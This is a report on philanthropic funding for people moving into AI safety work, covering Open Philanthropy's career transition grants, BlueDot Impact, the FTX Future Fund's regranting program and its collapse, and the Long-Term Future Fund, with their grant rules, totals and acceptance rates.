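# Open Philanthropy's career transition grants and other funders of individuals entering AI safety

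## Open Philanthropy's program for people starting or changing careers

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Technical researchers study what happens inside AI systems, test them for dangerous behavior and look for ways to keep them under human control, while people in governance work on laws, standards and company practices. Many of them come from other fields, such as physics, software engineering or constitutional law. Before an employer will hire them, they usually have to learn machine learning or a body of policy and produce work that shows they have learned it, which is hard to do in the evenings. Someone studying alone full time needs several months of living expenses, a master's student also needs tuition, and a think tank intern may be unpaid. A handful of philanthropic funders cover these costs by paying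 the person directly. People in AI safety use the term "upskilling grant" for money that buys time to study or practise for work in a new field.

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organization that researches causes and recommends grants, is the largest funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff of its own, so Open Philanthropy's staff find the grants and Good Ventures pays for most of them. On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark its growing work for other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had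 by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. This section uses the old name because most of the known grants to individuals predate the change.

Four other longtermist funders (those concerned with the long-run future) have paid for this kind of career move: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants, and the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, which gave outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants.

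### What the program pays for

Open Philanthropy has made grants to individuals for this purpose since 2020. One earlier application round, announced in *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, offered support mainly for graduate study, and only to people early in their careers. The program has since widened, and its current rules are in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*.

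The program aims to help people into careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. Anyone may apply, from any country and at any career stage, including people who already work on such risks. Open Philanthropy is most interested in risks from AI and biology. It pays for degrees, postdocs, unpaid internships, online courses, professional certificates, independent study and time to work out what to do next. Its examples of suitable applicants include a final-year undergraduate heading for a PhD in machine learning, a management consultant who wants three months to explore the field and apply for jobs, and a professor taking a year's sabbatical to look for a way into AI safety. Law school also qualifies if the applicant intends to work on relevant policy in government.

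Candidates submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV of up to two pages, any university transcripts, and answers to a few further questions on a form. Someone applying to several law schools and public-policy degrees with one career in mind can include them all in one application, but someone choosing between different careers, such as through policy school or a history PhD, must submit separate applications. Open Philanthropy's staff decide, sometimes with outside advice and sometimes after a brief video interview. They aim to review proposals within six weeks, though they warn it may take longer, and may move faster for candidates who need an early answer.

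The program has no deadline and no quota. Open Philanthropy intends to fund every application that clears its funding bar for the program, meaning the lowest value for money at which it will still make a grant. It does not publish that bar, so applicants cannot tell how strong an application needs to be.

### The test that the money must make a difference

Open Philanthropy wants its money to change what candidates are able to do. Candidates meet this criterion if they cannot find enough money elsewhere, or if the money they have found comes with serious restrictions, such as a PhD stipend that ties them to another research topic or requires them to teach. Staff may turn down a strong applicant with a good plan who already has equivalent support, such as university funding, because that person would have made the same move without the grant.

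One of the program's own examples is a recent physics PhD who wants funding for six months to work through a self-guided machine-learning curriculum and do projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The applicant's career stage and country would not be obstacles, and independent study is among the activities the program lists. The harder part is using the 250 words to explain how six months of study could lead to a research position and how holding that position could reduce risk from AI, with some evidence of having thought critically about both steps. Open Philanthropy accepts that such plans may well fail. The application would probably be rejected if the physicist had a paid offer to do the same interpretability work elsewhere, but presumably not if the offer were for a postdoc in condensed-matter physics, since that would pay for different work.

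The same logic applies after the award. Recipients have to report other income, and a separate Open Philanthropy policy sets out the consequences. Suppose the physicist receives $30,000, the sum in the funder's illustration of six months of full-time self-study. If a safety organization hires the physicist at the end of the fourth month, the physicist by default returns $10,000 for the two unused months. If the physicist instead joins a paid ten-week research mentorship, the grant pauses and ends ten weeks later than planned, with no extra money. Part-time work extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours worked. In the funder's illustration, a recipient who works 20 hours a week during the last two months of a six-month grant can either extend it to seven months or finish on time and give up $5,000. Extensions normally total six months at most.

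The rules for overlapping grants are stricter. If a second funder pays for the same activity in the same months, the recipient must return Open Philanthropy's share for those months, unless the other funder confirms that it meant to top up the first grant. Students must report any other award above $1,000 for tuition or living costs. As a result, people who find jobs quickly return part of their grant, though by then they have a salary, and applicants with offers from several funders in the field cannot count on keeping the full amount of each.

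### How much money has gone out

Open Philanthropy publishes a running total for the transition grants instead of listing each one. The latest total, in Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*, is $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. For 2022 to 2024, Good Ventures reported $6,412,496 in November 2024, and Open Philanthropy reported $6,725,013 in April 2025. The total therefore rose by about $1.07 million between November 2024 and June 2025. If the count starts in January 2022, the average is roughly $2.1 million a year. Neither organization appears to have published a later total.

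The program is a very small part of Open Philanthropy's work. The funder gave more than $400 million for AI safety in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, an advice organization funded mainly by Open Philanthropy.

Older awards make the total harder to calculate. In February 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,766,373 over two years under the heading *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. A second two-year award under the same heading followed in February 2022, at $4,830,145 according to Open Philanthropy and $4,783,000 according to Good Ventures. Both organizations call their figure an estimate because later years' tuition and exchange rates were not yet known. Biosecurity scholarships, which the program has since absorbed, were listed separately, and their published amounts varied even more. For the 2022 scholarships, Open Philanthropy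 has listed $2,426,491 in one place and $985,926 in another.

Open Philanthropy has not made clear whether the $7.5 million running total includes the $4.8 million award. Both figures cover money awarded in 2022 for much the same purpose, but they seem more likely to be separate because they are listed as separate entries with different amounts. In that case, the two early-career awards and the running total come to about $14.1 million between February 2021 and June 2025. If the running total includes the 2022 award, the sum is about $9.3 million, and only about $2.7 million went to everyone else who received a grant in the three and a half years the running total covers.

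Open Philanthropy has not published the number of grants for any year, the median grant size or the acceptance rate, which are the figures an applicant would most like to know. The $30,000 grant in its policy is an illustration and may be far from the average. Grant sizes must vary widely because the program pays for both three months of certificates and PhDs, so dividing the total by a guessed number of people would not help much in estimating a typical grant.

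### Four recipients

Open Philanthropy has published the stories of four people it funded. One of them, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when a course from BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety online, convinced her to change fields. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. She then interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models withstand attempts to bypass their safeguards. She now works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.

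Bryce Cai, the co-founder of a computational biology tools startup, received three to six months of support to move into technical AI safety. He dropped his original plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, offered him an internship, and he now works there full time. Robi Rahman, who came from chemical engineering, received a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree at Harvard. He then spent two years as a data scientist at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and has since joined the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cecil Abungu, whose field was constitutional law, received two grants. The first, in early 2020, funded a year of AI governance research. The second, in late 2021, supports a PhD at Cambridge alongside his work for ILINA, an African research program that Open Philanthropy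 also funds.

All four are still working on catastrophic risks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the program works, because Open Philanthropy chose them from an undisclosed number of recipients and could have published the same profiles even if many other grants had failed. The four were also capable before they received the money, so the program's effect is how much more they have done than they would have without it. The profiles contain only a couple of remarks about this. Cai estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without the grant, and Abungu says he would probably have had to take other work to finance his doctorate. These are real benefits, and perhaps good value, but on Cai's estimate the grant is not responsible for his whole career since.

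A proper measure would follow every grant recipient and compare them, two or three years later, with applicants who narrowly missed the bar. No published survey or evaluation of the program appears to do this. In a separate funding round for organizations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) judged career-advising and fellowship programs by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about per unit of budget. It could start the same calculation for its own grants to individuals by listing recipients and their current jobs, although it would be harder to determine what they would have done without the grants.

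### BlueDot Impact and the shortage of grantmakers

In May 2026 Open Philanthropy announced that for "the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications to the transition program jointly with BlueDot Impact, the organization whose course Souly had taken. Open Philanthropy would still make the final funding decisions. It does not appear to have announced since whether the arrangement ended or became permanent.

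BlueDot Impact was new to this kind of grant. In March 2026 it was still designing the scheme, under the title *The Bridge*. By April it was taking proposals of one or two pages, but BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* limited applications to people in its own network, such as course participants, alumni and facilitators. By November 2026 it had dropped that restriction and was accepting applications from people who had never taken its courses. It offered between $20,000 and $200,000 and promised a decision in about two weeks. It sends requests below $20,000 to a lighter scheme, Rapid Grants.

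BlueDot's terms differ from Open Philanthropy's. BlueDot requires a full-time commitment and will not fund a transition alongside a job, even a part-time one. It generally refuses to pay for a master's degree or a PhD because it thinks that, for most people, a degree is not the most direct route into the work. It expects weekly progress updates, regular conversations with a BlueDot contact and a final report. Recipients who find a full-time job return any unspent money. BlueDot's difference test is milder, since it asks only what the money would improve, such as by allowing an earlier start or a more ambitious plan. It cannot send money to about two dozen countries, including China, India and Russia. A student in India who hopes to take a master's degree abroad would do better with Open Philanthropy, while an engineer who has some safety research to show and could resign next month might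 prefer BlueDot.

BlueDot also publishes figures that Open Philanthropy does not. By November 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million in 84 transition grants, an average of about $63,000. It had also awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200, according to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. If BlueDot made all 84 transition grants after the design stage in March, it committed about 70 percent as much in some eight months as Open Philanthropy's running total shows for three and a half years.

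Some of the money for BlueDot's transition grants may come indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists a three-year grant of $25,649,888 for BlueDot's general support, which followed a two-year grant in 2024 that Open Philanthropy initially put at about $5 million. BlueDot can spend general support as it chooses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes to transition grants. Someone who applies to both funders will be judged by different people, but the money may come partly from the same source.

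Open Philanthropy gave no reason for sharing the evaluation, but lack of staff is a plausible one. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, has told potential recruits that a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". 80,000 Hours reports hearing of the same constraint from other major funders. Muehlhauser's statement is a recruiting pitch, and the reviewer discloses having once worked for Open Philanthropy. The shortage is also partly due to the funders' high standards for whom they will trust with millions of dollars.

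The numbers still make this plausible. Open Philanthropy planned to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, which would be over twice what it gave in 2025. To give out $30 million a year in upskilling grants of $30,000, a grantmaker would have to approve a thousand of them and also read all the unsuccessful applications. It could give the same amount to one organization after a single investigation. When staff time is scarce, it makes sense to let an organization with its own reviewers handle some of the grants to individuals. BlueDot needed staff for this work too, and in July 2026 it was advertising on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* for someone to lead its transition grants and oversee their evaluation.

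## The FTX Future Fund's regranting program and Open Philanthropy's response to its collapse

For part of 2022, people moving into AI safety had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund. It supported longtermist projects, mostly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund, launched that February, planned to spend at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. It lasted less than nine months, until FTX collapsed in November in a fraud for which a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried.

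### How regranting worked

Open Philanthropy's staff choose among applicants to its transition program. The Future Fund's regranting program relied instead on outside individuals, called regrantors, who it hoped would know promising people its own staff would never hear of. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nick Beckstead announced the program in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* on February 28, 2022, with a pilot group of about 20 people.

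In early April the fund expanded the group to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, most toward the lower end. More than 60 other people became grant recommenders, who had no budget but could suggest grants on a short form. The staff gave their suggestions some deference. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random to compare different versions of the idea. According to its *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, the fund set aside more than $100 million for a trial of about six months.

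A regrantor found someone worth funding, agreed on the plan and the amount with that person, and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff then checked mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the surrounding community. They did not usually reassess the merits from scratch, and they typically answered within 72 hours. If they approved, the fund paid the grantee. Regrantors could recommend people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest. They were less likely to get approval for organizations that effective altruist donors already supported, because the fund wanted to support new things.

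The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed projects they had started. It also increased the budgets of regrantors whose grants it liked. Regrantors showed little sign of rushing to spend, even though paying by volume could have tempted them to spend carelessly. By mid-June, more than half had made no grants, while a few had used up their whole budgets.

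The fund's best example of the method was its grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, contacted Leach and recommended a grant for full-time work on biosecurity policy. Open Philanthropy's transition program would not have sought Leach out. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down a pending offer from a law firm.

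### What the regrantors funded

By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including 60 in AI worth about $11 million. The 110 regrants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, an average of roughly $18,000 each, while the eleven of at least $500,000 totaled $23 million. The largest was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of language models. If the fund counted that grant under AI, it made up nearly half of the AI money.

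By then the fund had made 262 grants and investments in total, worth about $132 million. Regrantors therefore made almost two-thirds of the grants with less than a quarter of the money. The rest came from an open call for applications and from opportunities the staff found themselves.

| Route, to mid-June 2022 | Grants and investments | Total | Number under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | 110 |
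| Open call | 69 | about $27 million | 6 |
| Found by staff | 25 | about $73 million | 3 |

The last column matters most for someone changing careers, because a few months of living expenses usually cost less than $50,000. The fund received more than 1,700 applications in its three-week open call and accepted 4 percent of them, hardly any of which were for small grants. An individual who wanted a modest sum was far more likely to get it from a regrantor.

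The fund counted more than 30 regrants for "talent development and career transition", ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. It named three recipients: Leach; Andi Peng, who received $42,600 for salary and computing costs in AI alignment research; and Thomas Kwa, who received $37,500 for research on AI safety. Regrantors also gave more than 20 university students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. The fund did not make clear whether the 30 included these students, and it gave no total for either group. The 30 regrants probably totaled well under $5.25 million, the sum if each had been the maximum of $175,000, since Peng and Kwa received only about $40,000 each.

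The fund was pleased with the results. It thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants, but would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of them, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that the regrantors helped more by knowing about people than by judging grants differently. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, though this excludes the regrantors' own time. The fund made this assessment itself after a few months, and said its grants to newcomers showed promising signs but were too early to judge. It planned a more systematic review for October 2022 but does not appear to have published one before it collapsed.

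### The argument over secret regrantors

The fund did not publish its regrantors' names, so a physicist who wanted funding to spend six months learning machine learning could not look one up and apply. The physicist had to already know a regrantor or hope to be noticed by one. After the June update, a reader asked for a list of regrantors sorted by subject, which started an argument in the comments.

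Supporters of secrecy expected regrantors to be swamped with requests if their names became public. Applicants might read everything a regrantor had written and shape a proposal to match, and people with harmful projects could look for the one regrantor willing to fund them. One commenter worried that regrantors would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, and had heard from a former grantmaker who left the work partly because of the flattery. The same commenter accepted that secrecy risked nepotism, weak accountability and too much reward for socializing in the San Francisco Bay Area, but thought these risks were smaller than those of naming regrantors.

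The case for secrecy was stronger while the fund also had an open application form, which people without connections could use. By June the fund had shelved the open call, which it found slow and distracting to run. Connections were an advantage even with the form. Most of the open-call applications that interested the fund came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community, and one commenter with ties to that community first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. Another commenter referred people without connections to the Long-Term Future Fund, which welcomed applications for upskilling grants and had more capacity to judge them than most individual regrantors.

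One proposed compromise was for regrantors to describe anonymously what they were looking for and attach a form. Manifund, a later platform that adopted the Future Fund's model, goes further by publishing the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, and the regrantor's reasons.

### What happened to the grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that it probably could not honor many of its commitments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. Kettnaker had a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for tuition and living costs, but none of the money had arrived. The college gave Kettnaker until January 31 to find other money. Kettnaker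 found none, asked to put the PhD on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on February 1.

Grantees who had already been paid faced a possible clawback, a demand from the bankruptcy estate to return money paid out before the bankruptcy. Payments from the last 90 days before the filing were the most obviously exposed. Some grantees also felt uneasy about keeping money that might have belonged to FTX's customers. Legal help was hard to find. In *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel described an "onslaught of questions" and said most had to go unanswered, partly because a lawyer whose only client was Open Philanthropy could not advise its grantees.

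The estate soon set up a way to return money voluntarily. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned that a grantee who returned money without a written release could in principle face a second claim for the same sum. One American grantee told Howcroft of trying to return more than $150,000, but many others decided to wait. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million, said in April 2023 that none he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

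Molly, of Open Philanthropy's legal team, reported in *FTX Examiner Report* (2024) that letters did come later, including to many people with grants under $50,000. The estate's lawyers started with the largest of more than 1,200 charitable donations on their list. They recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it would bring in. Baird reported in *FTX Fallout Continues* (2024) that Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruist projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million.

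For most individuals, the threat ended in November 2024, when the estate's two-year deadline for suing grantees passed. In *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, Molly (2025) explained that recipients in the United States should be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement extending the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it. Grantees elsewhere may have to wait longer. One in New Zealand expected to be certain of being safe only after six years, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant. Another recipient gave the entire grant to charity after the deadline passed.

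### How much money individuals lost

The Future Fund had awarded $160 million by September 1, 2022, according to Fortune. The amount still unpaid when FTX collapsed that November is not public. Grantees also lost whatever the fund would have given in later years. If it had kept to its plans, the field lost at least tens of millions of dollars a year.

The share that would have gone to individuals who wanted to study or change careers is unknown. One student, judging by online groups and forums, told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That seems high, since the fund had made only 119 grants of any kind under $50,000 by mid-June, though it may have made many more over the summer or supported students through other organizations. Based on the June figures, a reasonable guess is that individuals would have received a few million dollars a year. That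 would be a small part of the whole gap but could easily match Open Philanthropy's transition program, which has averaged roughly $2 million a year.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and emergency grants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was the obvious place for stranded grantees to turn. Within days of the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. He expected it to last about a month while staff worked out how far to raise the funding bar. Existing application forms stayed open, but staff would mostly stop evaluating new applications. Karnofsky made an exception for urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially relatively small ones, so someone who needed a few months' living expenses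 by December still had a chance.

Soon afterward, in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees to apply for replacement money. It accepted applications from people who had never received their grants, people who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it, and others affected by the collapse. It let applicants attach the proposal they had sent to the Future Fund and discouraged them from writing anything new. It judged their work by the same standard as other longtermist applications, though it gave some weight to stability and continuity, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. When a reader suggested that it guarantee grantees against clawbacks, staff replied that they did not expect to do so. Another reader pointed out that such a guarantee could make grantees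 more attractive to sue.

Open Philanthropy has not published how many emergency grants it made. A commenter on the announcement asked for the number five months later and got no reply there. The only total it has published for individuals is $753,162 for career transition plans, in a grant record last updated in March 2024. That would have funded about 25 people at $30,000 each, the amount in Open Philanthropy's self-study example, but the actual grants may have been much larger or smaller. The total equals about 11 or 12 percent of what the transition program awarded from 2022 to 2024.

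Other emergency grants went to organizations and universities and have their own entries. One gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize. That was nearly half the total for individuals' career transitions.

The rescue also took up staff time. Ajeya Cotra began making grants at Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2022 and soon had to work full-time on applications from FTX grantees until about late January. Cotra was the only person there who focused mainly on technical AI safety until a colleague arrived in October 2023. Upskilling grants were probably affected less, because a separate team of eight usually handled them.

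### The higher bar

On January 30, 2023, Karnofsky announced that the pause had ended about a month earlier and explained how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar. Staff had ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders, by asking which of two grants they would keep if they could make only one. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, since the first million dollars might do more good than the second. They then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what Open Philanthropy could afford if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years.

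The staff decided to fund every grant in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, such as when a grant did not take too long to investigate. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over those 18 months would have ranked in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55 percent would have qualified under the new rules. He called the exercise "very messy" and pragmatic, and it rested heavily on intuition.

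The percentages measure dollars, so a few very large grants could change them substantially, and they do not show how a career changer's odds of acceptance had shifted. The method helps explain why Open Philanthropy does not publish its bar, which is a comparison with particular past grants that staff know well. Several organizations offered to have their own rankings made public, but Karnofsky did not release the list in that discussion. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funding, and he encouraged people to apply if in doubt.

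FTX's collapse was only one reason for the higher bar. Karnofsky also cited the fall in the stock market, particularly in Meta's shares, and the growing number of people seeking longtermist money. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. The decline led it to adjust the bar for its global health grants midway through the year, months before FTX failed. The longtermist bar would therefore probably have risen anyway, though perhaps by less and without a sudden pause.

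### Whether FTX caused the transition program to widen

After these events, Open Philanthropy renamed its early-career funding program "career development and transition funding" and explicitly opened it to people further along in their careers. The exact date is uncertain. The announcement appears above the emergency call in Bastian Stern's list of posts, which seems to run from newest to oldest, and Open Philanthropy was describing the grants in the new terms by November 2024.

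Open Philanthropy said it was changing the program's description to match "what we've already been doing in practice". It had designed the program in 2020 mainly for graduate study but had since been funding internships, independent study and career exploration as well. It still expected graduate study to account for a large fraction of the grants. Open Philanthropy did not mention FTX, but the timing would also fit an effort to take over the career changers whom the Future Fund had left behind. The emergency grants had just brought its staff into contact with a group of them.

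Some evidence from before the collapse supports this account. Cecil Abungu's first grant, in early 2020, paid for a year of AI governance research rather than a degree. Berger also said that open calls during 2022 had led to hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects. A funder's own explanation may leave things out, and Open Philanthropy had good reason not to mention FTX. Even so, the evidence suggests the collapse had little to do with the new rules. Its clearer effects on individuals were a delay of some weeks, a higher standard for funding that also applied to other causes, and the $753,162 in emergency money.

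Yearly counts of transition grants, split by career stage and by whether the grant paid for a degree, would help show whether practice changed after November 2022, but these counts are unpublished.

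## The Long-Term Future Fund

A career changer who knew nobody in the field could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund while the FTX Future Fund was running and for almost four years after it failed. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly to reduce risks from AI. Anyone could donate to it, and it also took money from institutions, mainly Open Philanthropy. It was one of four funds in EA Funds, which started in 2017 within the effective altruism movement. In 2023 its fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a registered charity that received and paid out money on its behalf.

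At first, the fund accepted applications for only part of the year. In early 2019 it opened its application form for about a month, then reopened it for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). By 2023 the form was always open.

### How the fund judged applications

Most of the fund's managers worked on it part-time. In August 2023 they included a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, a Cambridge PhD student working on AI safety, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong. EA Funds paid managers $60 an hour, though many worked for free (EA Funds, 2023). Grantmakers rarely get clear feedback on their decisions, and EA Funds thought people who worked directly on the problems would judge grants better.

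One manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. The fund leaned toward approval when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it considered one person's excitement a better sign of a potential big success than a consensus in which nobody was thrilled. In one case, the managers voted to approve $99,330 for a group that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. One manager strongly supported the grant, while two others who had studied the application doubted that it met the bar.

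When setting stipends, fund managers often started from 70 percent of what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place they planned to live. If the applicant had asked for roughly that much, the manager usually agreed. Managers were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so asking for too little was risky.

*April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a median reply time of 29 days, somewhat shorter than the six weeks Open Philanthropy aims for. It also reported that the fund accepted 37.4 percent of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, including those turned down without a full evaluation (desk rejections). Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) gave a much lower acceptance rate for the following 11 months.

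| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The average grant hardly changed while the acceptance rate fell by almost half. The fund had less money and responded by supporting fewer people instead of giving each of them less. It was also getting more applications, about 90 a month in early 2023, up from 35 in late 2021.

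### Study grants that Open Philanthropy might also have made

The fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for nine months of tuition toward a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, starting in September 2023. Open Philanthropy's transition program also pays for this kind of study. Mukobi had earned top grades as an undergraduate there, done AI safety internships and started Stanford's AI alignment group. Some fund managers were skeptical of his research ideas but did not think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills.

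They were also unsure about paying for master's degrees in general, so they compared Mukobi with graduates of MATS, a mentorship program for new AI safety researchers. Those graduates often applied to the fund to continue their projects. They thought Mukobi was better than the typical MATS graduate at setting his own direction, though he might get less relevant mentoring at Stanford. They also expected a master's student to have more social support than someone doing research alone. Mukobi finished in March instead of June, so he did not need the whole grant. Four of the six PhD programs he applied to accepted him.

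The fund gave Philip Quirke $61,000 in February 2024 for six months of study to speed up his move into AI safety. The grant was also meant to produce a paper and some software, according to Zhang and colleagues. In July 2022 the fund gave Samuel Nellessen $4,524 for six months of machine learning and related study, and a month later it gave Simon Skade $35,625 for three months of study on the alignment problem. These grants come to about $750 a month for Nellessen, $10,000 for Quirke and $12,000 for Skade. Open Philanthropy's example of a self-study grant comes to $5,000 a month. Differences in location, earning power and the amount each person requested presumably explain part of the spread.

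Some people received money from more than one of these funders. Robi Rahman, one of the four people Open Philanthropy profiled, received $4,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2022 for part-time community building. Thomas Kwa, whom a Future Fund regrantor had supported before the collapse, received $14,880 and then $75,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2023.

Mukobi's grant went well, but the fund chose it as a highlight, much as Open Philanthropy chose its four profiles. In August 2023 EA Funds said it was working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. It does not appear to have published results before the fund closed, so the fund's success rate with study grants is unknown.

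### Money and staff from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022 according to Bergal and colleagues, or 40 percent according to EA Funds' August 2023 appeal to donors. Open Philanthropy also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year for the four funds together.

The two organizations also shared people. Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy two months later, and held both positions for more than two years, working for the fund as a volunteer. Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Bergal warned applicants not to treat one funder's decision as a sign of what the other would decide, but people who applied to the fund after Open Philanthropy rejected them were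 applying to a body chaired by an Open Philanthropy employee.

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that the two organizations would separate. Bergal would step down by October, and Parikh would stop meeting with Zabel. Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 that others donated, and would give the fund up to $3.5 million through the match.

Parikh wanted small projects to depend less on a single funder and people in the field to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Within the fund, some managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds considered necessary. Separation would also let EA Funds back work that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and would limit the damage if either organization got into trouble.

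Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps. Zabel wrote that they wanted other grantmakers to guard against Open Philanthropy's blind spots, but also to save money for the projects they thought best. The match was meant to give more weight to outside donors' judgment, and Zabel cautioned that it was not a strong endorsement of the fund. EA Funds added that Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce risks to its reputation.

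The separation mainly changed who chaired the fund and how it raised money for grants. The match could be seen as a polite way for Open Philanthropy to withdraw, since it had raised its own bar that January and one commenter suspected that the fund no longer met it. Zabel's caution fits that reading. But Open Philanthropy was offering up to $3.5 million that it could have spent on its own grants, and it was still paying EA Funds' running costs when EA Funds announced that it would join the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

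Some donors had disliked the old arrangement. In a comment on EA Funds' announcement, one wrote that the fund had looked like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to give to their friends. The donor later conceded this impression might be outdated or unfair.

### The shortage of 2023

The separation came when the fund was already short of money. At the start of July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending. The managers thought they could find $1 million a month of projects worth funding, but expected only about $120,000 a month in donations. Open Philanthropy's match would raise that to $360,000, leaving $640,000 a month of good projects unfunded.

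Each donated dollar would become three, so EA Funds calculated that another $213,000 a month from donors would close the gap. This calculation left out the cap on matching funds, which would have run out before the six months were over. In its late August appeal, EA Funds accounted for the cap and asked donors for about $2.7 million over six months, including $200,000 for running costs. That was about $2 million more than it expected to receive without an appeal.

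Meanwhile the fund put on hold about the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had cleared its threshold. Not every applicant knew about the hold, and one who had applied at the end of April emailed twice without getting a reply, for which the fund later apologized. The fund had already raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 after the FTX collapse, a change that would have ruled out 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants. By August 2023 the threshold was 2.9.

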